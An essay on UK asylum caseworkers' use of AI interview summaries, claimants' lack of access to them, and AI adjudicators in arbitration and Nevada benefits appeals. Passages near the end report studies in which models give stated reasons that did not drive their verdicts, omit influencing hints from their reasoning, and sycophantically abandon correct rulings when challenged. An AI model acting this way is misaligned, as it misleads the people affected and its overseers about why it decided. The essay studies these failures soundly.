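Courts let a decision-maker rely on a summary if it contains everything that matters. The person who gave the evidence is often the one most likely to notice an omission, but only if they know the summary exists and can read it. The British asylum system does not tell claimants about the summary or let them read it.

### From interview to decision

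Someone who seeks asylum in the UK must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. Often the main evidence is what they say in a long interview with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office records and transcribes the interview, and the claimant may correct the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, not necessarily the interviewer, then decides the claim.

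Since April 2026 caseworkers have also had a summary of the transcript, which the Asylum Case Summarisation tool produces using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country by summarising the Home Office's own country notes. Sam Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the transcript but can't see the summary of it.

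### What the pilot tested

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots of both tools in 2024. For the summarisation tool, caseworkers logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without. Those who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9 percent because they were inaccurate or left information out. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions, found that a similar proportion were sound with and without the tool, and concluded that the summaries had not affected quality. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot couldn't show how caseworkers decide when a summary is wrong.

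Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly. Only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information, and 6 were not fully confident in it. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

### What happened after April 2026

Once the tool reached all caseworkers, specialists checked only a sample of its summaries. They reviewed 203 between April and July 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At the first review, 22 percent failed. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again, about 15 percent of the whole sample.

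If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the margin of error on the lower figure is about five points either way, so the true rate is probably above the pilot's 9 percent. But the two tests applied different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary withdrawn. The later marking form has a score for whether a summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score there doesn't make the summary fail. A summary fails only if the reviewer thinks it useless for getting to know the case or scores it badly for factual consistency. A summary that never mentions the claimant's arrest could therefore pass, provided the rest is accurate and the reviewer finds it useful.

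*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, estimates that the specialists checked 0.3 percent of summaries. The estimate assumes that the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in four months, a figure based on the Home Office's caseload because the department has not published the real number. Even if the tool produced only a tenth as many, the specialists would have checked fewer than 3 percent.

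Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in those four months. If 15 percent of even 7,000 summaries were unfit for use, there would have been about 1,000 to report. The gap means that the Home Office can't rely on these reports to find out how often the tool fails. It doesn't prove that caseworkers missed the errors, because busy people often don't file reports.

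The totals don't show the promised increase in speed either. According to EIN, the Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions were about 42 percent lower after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Staffing, the mix of claims and many other things affect that number, so the drop isn't evidence that the summaries slowed anyone down.

### Does the summary replace the transcript?

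The Home Office decided not to tell claimants about the summarisation tool. In reply to a freedom of information request, it explained that the summary is "an additional aide" and that the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. The minister Alex Norris similarly told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

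The pilot measured the 23-minute saving in time spent reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because people read faster when they already know what a document is about, and a caseworker returning to a case after some weeks may need only a reminder. For a 50-page transcript, the averages would mean reading a page in 59 seconds instead of 86, which is quick but possible.

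However, a caseworker who reads every page may still read it differently after seeing a summary. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on labelling quotations, people drifted towards the model's suggestions even though they could see the original text. The Home Office explored this risk in 11 interviews, and no caseworker thought the summary had influenced a decision. But people are poor judges of such influence, so the interviews are weak evidence. A better test would be to give some caseworkers a summary that omits a known fact and check whether the fact still appears in their decisions.

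### The argument for a right to see it

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, analysed the tools in a legal opinion of 22 February 2026, the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The organisation commissioned the opinion and campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The barristers worked from published information, and no court is bound by their view. They concluded that:

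- As a matter of fairness, claimants have a right to know that AI is involved and how, and to see the summary.
- The Home Office has a heightened duty to inquire into the tools before adopting them. It should measure their errors, their bias and their effect on the quality of decisions, consider alternatives, and keep monitoring.
- A caseworker who relies on the summary instead of the transcript may decide unlawfully, because a fact that the tool has processed is not a fact that the caseworker has considered.
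- On the known facts, caseworkers are not delegating their decisions to the tools, though this could change with how they use them.

The disclosure point is the most contestable. Ordinarily, people must know the gist of the case against them so that they can answer it. An AI summary condenses what the claimant said without adding any accusation, and the claimant already has the transcript. Nobody expects caseworkers to show claimants the notes they make while reading. A judge who believed that caseworkers read every page of the transcript might well decide that disclosing it was enough.

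One of the barristers' precedents, *Eisai* (2008), helps to answer this. A drug company challenged the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. The body had relied on an economic model in a spreadsheet and given the company a copy it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version. The company could see the model's assumptions but could not test what the model did with them. An asylum claimant who has the transcript without the summary is in a similar position. The comparison with private notes is also weak, because caseworkers write their own notes after reading the source, whereas the AI writes the summary before they start.

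If the caseworker relies on the summary, a claimant who hasn't seen it has lost the chance to correct the document that mattered. Seeing the summary would add little if the caseworker reads the transcript closely, but claimants have no way to establish whether that happens. The barristers suggest an audit trail showing that the caseworker consulted the source material. This would help, although a log can show only that someone opened a file.

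Data protection law offers a second route that doesn't depend on who made the decision. People in the UK generally have the right to see their personal data and to have errors in it corrected. A summary of someone's interview is personal data, and often concerns their religion, politics or sexuality. An exemption for immigration control applies only where these rights would be likely to prejudice that control, and the barristers could not see how correcting a summary would do so.

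They also questioned whether the Home Office needed generated text at all. Software could instead index the transcript, for example by listing paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 under torture. An index can miss a passage, as a summary can, but it directs the caseworker to the claimant's own words and leaves much less room to misstate them.

### What officials have done since

The pressure so far has come mainly from Parliament and campaigners. Two MPs from different parties, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, asked eleven written questions and wrote two letters to ministers between March and August 2026. The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office confirmed, in response to one question, that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI guidance, the AI Playbook. In August the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the Home Office still did not specifically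 tell claimants about AI, and said that testing of the policy search tool had stopped.

The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, where departments have listed summarising tools for the courts and for school inspections. The Home Office says its records are forthcoming.

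Regulators have not ruled on whether claimants should know about the summaries. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner let the department withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly to protect policymaking. That decision concerned the public's right to information and did not address the Home Office's duties to each claimant.

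The borders inspector may look at the tools next year. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes how the inspector asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics, and had earlier found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations. No court has yet tested the barristers' argument.

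### What a correction step would add and cost

Letting claimants correct the summary helps keep it accurate because they know things that no reviewer does. A specialist can spot a wrong date by comparing the summary with the transcript, but only the claimant may notice that the summary mentions a cousin's warning and omits that the cousin was a police officer, which was why the claimant fled.

Doctors' notes give a rough idea of how often people find such errors. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 23,000 American patients who had read notes about their own appointments. About one in five reported a mistake, and about 40 percent of those thought it was serious. The researchers did not verify each complaint, and most asylum claimants would find checking harder than these patients did. Still, the survey suggests that people find things to correct even in accounts written by trained professionals.

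Disclosure also matters for the respect that the Supreme Court emphasised in *Osborn*. A claimant who knows about the summary can object to it, ask the caseworker to look at a particular answer, or mention it on appeal. Telling claimants without letting them respond shows them less respect, because they learn that a machine has condensed the worst events of their life and can do nothing about it. Authorities have a motive to stay silent, because people feel less heard once they know that a message came from AI. But keeping claimants confident by not telling them how the Home Office handled their account does not show them more respect.

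The step need not take much time or money. Claimants can already correct the transcript, so the Home Office could send the summary with it and set one deadline for both. If one claimant in three replied and each reply took a caseworker 15 minutes, that would average 5 minutes per case, out of the 23 saved. The Open Rights Group opinion cites a press estimate of about £4,000 for each asylum appeal. If translating a two-page summary cost £40, the translation would pay for itself by preventing one appeal per hundred claims. If the claimant corrects the transcript, the tool should summarise it again so that the summary doesn't repeat the error.

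The strongest practical objection is that claimants could use the summary to work out what matters and improve their story. But they can already send further evidence, lawyers already tell them what matters, and the caseworker can compare any correction with the transcript and the recording.

### When the person can't judge the summary

The summary is in English, which many claimants can't read. Machine translation costs little, but a second model could make it harder to notice the nuance that the first one lost. A claimant may also have no lawyer and not know that a missing detail is legally important. Someone can approve an accurate description of their beatings without noticing that it leaves out the reason for them, and a claim can fail without a reason that the law recognises, such as religion or politics.

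Trauma makes checking harder still. Some people can't bear to read an account of what happened to them, and some remember it differently each time. In a British study, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about the same events and found discrepancies between the two accounts, even though they had no obvious reason to lie. Caseworkers look for inconsistencies when judging whether to believe someone, so a correction step could hurt the claimants it is meant to protect. The Home Office would need a rule that treats any correction to the summary as fixing the model's mistake, never as a change in the claimant's story.

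EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* reports on an editorial by the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that works with survivors of torture and trafficking, and academic colleagues. They argued that AI tools may lose nuances of language and culture in testimony and so lead officials to disbelieve truthful people. They asked for clear communication with applicants about AI.

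For these reasons, a claimant's silence is poor evidence that the summary was right. An authority that treated every unanswered summary as approved would shift the work of checking onto the people least able to do it. It could instead pay for an adviser or an independent reader to compare the two documents whenever a claimant has no lawyer. Some claimants would also need to talk the summary through with a person they trust.

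### Ways of letting people check

Designers have several ways to let people check an account before anyone uses it, and each catches different errors.

| Design | Who checks | Errors it is good at catching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only, as in UK asylum cases | Claimant | Mistakes in the record | Leaves the summary unchecked |
| Summary read aloud at the end of the interview | Claimant, with the interpreter still present | Misunderstandings | Tired or frightened people tend to agree |
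| Written summary before the decision | Claimant and any lawyer | Omissions and wrong emphasis | Needs time and translation |
| Summary with a transcript reference for every point | Caseworker | Invented or distorted points | Does not reveal omissions |
| Draft group statement open to criticism, as in the Habermas Machine | Everyone in the group | Views that got too little weight | The group can still prefer a version that one member rejects |

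References and review by the claimant work particularly well together because references let a caseworker check what an AI summary contains, and the claimant can point out what it omits. An AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association also has the parties confirm its account of their arguments before it continues.

The wording of the request also matters. Asking "Is this correct?" invites a quick yes from someone who fears offending the authority. Asking "What is the most important thing this leaves out?" is harder to answer without reading the text, and it directs people to omissions, the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss.

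The round of criticism in the Habermas Machine gave the minority more weight, so letting people check an AI's account can change its content. But those participants were discussing public questions in their own language, and nothing depended on the answer. Nobody has published a comparable trial with claimants. The Home Office could run one by sending the summary to a random half of claimants and comparing corrections, decisions and appeal results.

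### What the decision letter should say

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but the immigration rules require the Home Office to give them when it refuses asylum. Courts expect those reasons to show that the caseworker properly considered every factor in the claimant's favour. Reasons let the claimant see whether the caseworker understood the case, and give them something definite to appeal against.

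A decision letter should tell the claimant what the AI did and what the official read. For example, it could say: "A language model summarised your interview. I read the summary and then the full transcript. I did not accept your account of the arrest because of your answers to questions 41 and 67." The claimant can then check the reasoning against their own copy of the transcript. A line saying only that the authority "may use AI tools" would not tell them what the AI did or help them check the decision. Writing the fuller passage also forces the caseworker to go back to the transcript. The letter should also explain how to get a copy of the summary.

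For this to work, the caseworker has to write the reasons. If the same model drafts the letter from its own summary, the letter will leave out anything the summary missed, and may still read as a careful decision.

References protect claimants only if somebody checks them. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, November 2026) describes a Canadian case in which an adjudicator took away the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016. A Federal Court judge said the phantom citation undermined the decision. Language models are known for inventing citations, but people also miscopy them, and the fault would be the same either way.

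For the policy search tool, the letter should name the country note and its date. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that these notes are summaries and are slow to change, so the tool produces summaries of summaries. The Home Office publishes the notes, so a claimant's lawyer can look up the passage, but only if the letter identifies it.

Some tools affect a decision without producing any text that the claimant could correct. According to EIN, Dutch officials use a program called Casematcher to compare a new claim with earlier ones. The Helen Bamber Foundation's editorial warns that a story may look invented if it is too much like earlier ones, or improbable if it is too different. If such a comparison makes an official doubt a claimant, the claimant needs to be told before the decision, so that they can explain, for example, that the stories are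 alike because forty people from one village fled the same massacre.

European law has moved further towards requiring this. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The high-risk list covers systems that help officials examine asylum applications, though the duties may not apply until late 2027. But the Act exempts some tools that only prepare material for a human assessment, and a supplier could argue that a summariser does that. This would be much the same as the Home Office's argument that the summary is only an aid. To test it, a regulator would have to find out what caseworkers actually read.

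## Can an AI judge a hearing with an open and impartial mind?

The Home Office says its software only helps caseworkers read. Other bodies let an AI propose the result. An AI adjudicator decides a dispute or claim, or drafts the decision for a person to approve. The two best-documented examples are in American arbitration and Nevada's unemployment appeals. In both, a person makes the final ruling after seeing the AI's answer.

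### An arbitrator that works from documents

In arbitration, two parties agree, usually in a contract, to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute. Courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025) announced a service in which AI drafts the award in construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the system learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards, and the consultancy McKinsey helped to develop it. The service first took claims of up to $25,000, as The National Law Review reported, and has since opened to commercial cases.

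The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If the other side refuses, the claimant gets the $2,500 filing cost back.
2. The parties take turns to upload their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn.
3. The AI summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the party confirms or corrects the summary. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, and both parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator to read.
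4. The AI analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The parties never see the analysis or the draft. Once they have the award, they can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical or arithmetical errors, but not to reconsider the result. Parties in ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft either, but their arbitrator has formed a view before writing it down.

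The American Arbitration Association stresses that a person always decides. Its *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that an AI lacks the professional responsibility of a human arbitrator, who therefore remains responsible for the award. The association's rules make it clearer that the AI decides first, because the parties consent to it making "a preliminary decision". The web page advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent but doesn't give a figure for how often the human arbitrator changes the result. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggested that parties would want to know this. They should want to know, but the figure would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators approved 98 percent of drafts, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be swayed by whatever they read first, as people were in the labelling experiments.

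### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Parties to an arbitration choose the AI, but unemployed people in Nevada are not asked whether they want one involved in their benefits appeals. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, as described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

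By March 2026 Nevada was about to start using an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A referee must sign off on each ruling. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. Christopher Sewell, director of the department adopting it, said these faults were fixed. Under the contract, at least 90 percent of the tool's decisions had to be correct in the judgment of state workers. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught half of them, 50 people or employers would still get the wrong ruling. Whether that is better or worse than the referees did alone depends on their own error rate, which the 90 percent figure doesn't measure.

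The time savings are also uneven. The tool takes about five minutes and the referee's review another 10 to 30, so a ruling takes roughly 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI. The simplest appeals therefore get no faster, and nearly all of the saving comes from the complicated ones, where a referee has the most reason to go back to the record.

The strength of Nevada's design is that the referee who signs the ruling also held the hearing, so the person deciding has heard the witnesses and can notice when a draft leaves out something they said. An asylum caseworker who did not conduct the interview can't make that check. The weakness is that claimants have no say in the use of AI. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, objects that people can't opt out and may not know that AI wrote their ruling.

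Courts have moved less far. In Germany, the local court in Frankfurt tested a program called Frauke on air passengers' claims for compensation. It picked out details such as the length of the delay and offered the judge standard passages for the judgment. Most American federal judges have no official tool of that kind. According to Lawfare, they can do without the most advanced AI, try it through a personal account on consumer terms, or use whatever comes with their legal research service. If a judge uses a personal account, the parties have no way to learn which model played a part in their case.

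### Who can alter the judge?

The rule that nobody may judge their own case is mainly about having an interest in the outcome. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who tried people for alcohol offences and received his costs only if he convicted them. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. An AI adjudicator earns nothing from its verdicts, so the test has to apply to the people who build it, pay for it and can change it.

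In Nevada, the department whose decision the claimant is challenging chose the supplier and tests the tool, and its own staff decide which rulings count as correct. It also has a reputational stake in the tool. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which entered the project for an award, listed a cut of up to 75 percent in the time taken to reach decisions and a significant improvement in consistency. The department had not yet started using the tool, so those results presumably came from testing.

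None of this makes the arrangement unlawful by itself. Federal law requires states to offer people refused unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, but the referees were already department employees before the AI was introduced. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may both investigate and judge a case without automatically breaching due process. Such a system relies on the referee's independence from the rest of the department to protect claimants.

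Pressure on human adjudicators tends to leave traces. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration singled out for review the judges who most often ruled in favour of disability claimants. The judges noticed and their association sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticised the agency's preoccupation with how often judges allowed claims. But a department could shift an AI's rulings just by adding a line to its instructions, perhaps an innocuous one such as "give particular weight to the employer's written records". Every draft would change from the next morning, and referees would receive no memo that they could leak.

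The choice of model may matter even more than the instructions it is given. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract for a better deal if the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The models were advising rather than judging, but an agency that tested several models on its old appeals could see which one ruled for the agency most often, buy that one, and truthfully report that it was accurate.

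The AI system's supplier can have an interest in the case. If a former Google employee appealed in Nevada, a system built by Google would draft the ruling. A referee who had worked for Google's legal department would have to consider stepping aside.

The arbitration association has no stake in which party wins a given case, though, like any such body, it depends on the businesses that bring it work. Its rules treat the human arbitrator and the AI differently, even in the same case. The human must disclose any interest or relationship that might raise doubts about their impartiality, and if a party objects on a ground such as bias, the association replaces them. The rules require no disclosure about the AI, even if one party's old disputes were among the 1,500 awards it learned from. The association may "review or direct the AI as needed", and the parties agree not to call its staff as witnesses,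 so a party who suspected interference would struggle to prove it. The AI also picks the human who will review its draft. The rules set no criteria for that choice, though nothing suggests that the AI favours arbitrators who rarely make changes.

### The same case before judges and models

An adjudicator with no stake in the result may still lean towards one side. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested whether language models do by giving them a case that other researchers had written for 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman is terribly injured in a crash while a friend is driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

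The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions:

- The court sat either in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule (apply the law of the place where the accident happened), or in South Dakota, which has a looser standard (apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case, here supposed to be the state where both friends lived).
- The crash happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
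- Either the woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

The judges had 50 minutes. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, 200 runs in all, and then repeated the exercise with other models.

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
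| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic person to a detectable degree. But when the judges departed from the law, they mostly did so by not applying the Kansas cap. The law called for the cap in 46 percent of their cases, and they applied it in 31 percent. In one version, where the loose standard pointed to Kansas and the injured woman was the more sympathetic person, only 18 percent of them applied Kansas law. They may well have thought it unjust to take away two thirds of her money.

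GPT-4.1's score of 50 percent shows why consistency isn't enough. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both friends lived. Its rulings for Wyoming litigants would have been consistently wrong.

The judges are probably better than their 52 percent suggests. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard lists several factors, so a judge who gave more weight to the place of the crash did not necessarily err. Judges normally also have clerks and more than 50 minutes. And the facts of the case were already settled, whereas most of the work in an unemployment hearing is finding out whether the employee quit or was forced out.

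*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an earlier, sharper test of an irrelevant fact, in which models decided an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had also decided. The defendant was described either as regretting the war and working for reconciliation afterwards or as publicly ridiculing the tribunal, neither of which bears on his guilt. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half received one against it.

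When the precedent supported the conviction, every judge upheld it for the unpleasant defendant, but only 40 percent did for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 96 percent of runs for the unpleasant defendant and 100 percent for the remorseful one. The judges' percentages are rough because only about eight judges decided each version, but their overall tendency to go easier on the remorseful defendant was statistically significant.

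Unlike GPT-4o, some newer models treated the unpleasant and remorseful defendants differently. Llama 4 Scout was harder on the unpleasant one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one of its two settings, was harder on the remorseful one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it could not process the longest documents and had to work from summaries. That explanation is doubtful, because by their own description the cues appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received word for word. Since models differ in this way, an authority can't assume that a replacement will be as impartial as the model before it.

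Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who never departs from the rules is the better judge. GPT-4o ruled much as 91 law students had, and few people would rather have a student than a judge. They argue that experienced judges depart from rules to avoid bad results, and that the public accepts the law partly for that reason. But the argument doesn't distinguish between two kinds of departure. Going easy on a man because he is likeable is partiality, and the next defendant has every right to complain. Resisting a cap that leaves a badly injured person with a third of her damages reflects a view about justice, which the judges seem to have applied whether or not they liked her. The first violates procedural fairness much more clearly than the second.

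How much the law leaves to judgement also matters. Posner and Saran describe a study of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by 41.9 percent with no rise in crime. Under the statute, judges were to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, which a computer can learn to predict. Few hearings depend on a single measurable question. Sales lists the end of capricious decisions as a benefit of automation, since no official can check each ruling against all the earlier ones, but he also notes the risk of rigid decisions that miss an exceptional case.

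### When the order of the arguments decides the case

The order in which a judge hears the parties' arguments should not affect who wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) tested this by having AI advocates argue both sides of legal cases before a range of AI judges, then presenting the same arguments in the opposite order. Depending on the model, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. Tossing a coin would change the winner in half of trials, so the worst model did no better than chance. Some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, tended to favour whichever party came first, and others, including Claude Haiku, whichever came second.

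Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the two models that followed the law in all 200 runs of the car crash case. The two findings are compatible because the crash had an answer that a careful reader could work out, and order probably matters most when the arguments are close, as they tend to be in cases that reach a hearing. Older models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whom Posner and Saran cite, repeatedly put the same legal disputes to three leading models of 2024 with the randomness set to zero, and the least stable model gave inconsistent answers on up to half of the questions.

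Bias from reading order is worse than random noise when the order never varies. In arbitration the claimant files first. If a program read the papers in the order they arrived and leaned towards the first party, it would favour claimants in every case it handled, and nobody could detect this from a single award. The problem is easy to fix, since a program can judge each case in both orders and refer any case where the answers differ to a person, who would decide it without seeing a draft.

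Researchers can't easily rerun a case with a human judge, so evidence of inconsistency is harder to collect and interpret than it is for an AI. The best-known study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. Critics replied that the boards usually heard prisoners without lawyers last, which could explain much of the fall. If the decisions had been made by an AI, a researcher could have settled the question quickly by rerunning the same cases in a different order.

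### A mind that moves for the right reasons

A fair decision-maker must also be able to change its mind. English law has long held that an official with discretion may follow a policy but must listen to anyone with something new to say, a principle the House of Lords set out in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971). This suggests testing whether an AI adjudicator changes its ruling when given a new and decisive document, but not when the losing party simply insists that the ruling is wrong.

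Language models may not be impartial. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examined models that grade the work of other AI systems. Their verdicts were highly stable when the researchers asked again, but the models often reversed them when someone challenged them in conversation. The models' stated confidence did not show which verdicts were vulnerable. These were not legal cases, but a likely cause is sycophancy, which can also spoil an AI interview, and a party in a courtroom would have a strong reason to exploit it.

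To see how much damage this could do, suppose an AI drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 are wrong, as Nevada's contract would allow. All 1,000 losers object, but only the 100 who lost wrongly can point to a decisive document.

| AI judge | Corrects a wrong ruling | Abandons a right ruling | Wrong rulings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immovable | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Too yielding | 90% | 85% | 775 |
| Open-minded | 90% | 5% | 55 |

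The yielding judge rules for whoever speaks last, even when the other party is right, though it would look open if tested only with good arguments. Even the open-minded judge overturns one right ruling for every two wrong ones it corrects, because right rulings are so much more common than wrong ones. An adjudicator that hears objections to its own decisions therefore needs to be very hard to move without new evidence.

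The same kind of system can be stubborn in another way. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the remorseful defendant's appeal by various philosophies of judging, including one that looks beyond formal rules to the consequences, it upheld the conviction every time. So general instructions about how to judge may leave a ruling untouched while a determined objector overturns it. (Different models did different tasks in these two studies, so the contrast is only suggestive.)

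Both real systems avoid the danger by never letting anyone argue with the AI about its ruling. Nevada's tool works from a finished record, and in arbitration the parties' comments on the case summary go to the human arbitrator. The human alone must then be open to persuasion, and in arbitration there is little time for that. The award is normally due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments, and in that time the arbitrator must consider the comments, review the AI's analysis and check its draft.

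### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A losing party relies on the written reasons to judge whether the adjudicator listened. Those reasons can be fluent and legally sound but unconnected with what produced the result. In their war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its votes then no longer depended significantly on which precedent it had received. Yet 89 percent of its written rationales still cited precedent, so a defendant reading one of these would have thought that the precedent decided his appeal.

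The philosophy test showed the reverse pattern. Asked to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still relied on the precedent, added an argument about the realities of modern warfare, and reached the same verdict. When a model adds reasons to suit the request but its conclusion doesn't change, the new reasons seem to have played no part in reaching it.

Some newer models write out their working before they answer, but that working can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers at Anthropic added hints at the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of that time, its working mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of cases.

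Human judges are not always candid about their reasons either. The remorseful defendant clearly influenced the federal judges, but none of the 31 mentioned sympathy. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, a mistake GPT-4o never made in 100 runs.

Anyone with access to an AI can check whether the reason it gives is the real one. If a draft denies benefits because the claimant resigned, the department can change that one fact, run the case again and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the resignation was not the reason. The department can also change the claimant's or employer's name, which should make no difference. Nobody can run these tests on a referee, who will remember the case. But the claimant can't run them on the AI, because the system is held by the department, which is the claimant's opponent.

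Human sign-off can also hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a Nevada referee approves an AI's draft mainly because the claimant seemed evasive in the hearing. The AI worked from a transcript, so the draft gives other reasons, perhaps a gap in the dates, but the referee signs it because the result seems right. If the claimant then goes to court, she will have to explain the dates, and nobody will ask her about the evasiveness.

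## Does being heard require a human listener?

Suppose a later version of Nevada's tool gave the same ruling whichever side it read first, changed that ruling only for new evidence, and stated the reasons that had produced it. A woman who lost her benefits might still say that nobody had heard her. Lawyers and philosophers have argued on several grounds that she would be right, mostly before language models could hold a conversation.

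Three cases help to separate these arguments. Each has a human decision-maker, but not all of them involve much listening.

- In the written appeal, an official reads the woman's letter carefully and answers it with reasons. The two never meet.
- The exhausted official has two minutes for each file, or 210 files in a seven-hour day. He glances at her letter and signs the refusal.
- In the unread report, an AI interviewer talks to her for an hour, asks good questions and writes an accurate account. The official who decides never opens it.

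### A judge who must answer arguments

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that the defining feature of adjudication, the settling of disputes by a court or arbitrator, is the affected party's guaranteed opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He pointed out that having a judge does not distinguish adjudication from other ways of deciding things, because livestock shows have judges too. Those judges should be impartial and may even work for the government, but they don't have to let farmers argue their case. Fuller concluded that adjudication needs a judge, and an impartial one, because the affected party must have that opportunity.

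The guarantee matters because people can argue almost anywhere without anyone having to listen. Fuller observed that a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast does nothing very wrong, but a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument does. Because argument is the party's only way of taking part, the proceeding is "a farce" unless somebody can defend the decision on general grounds.

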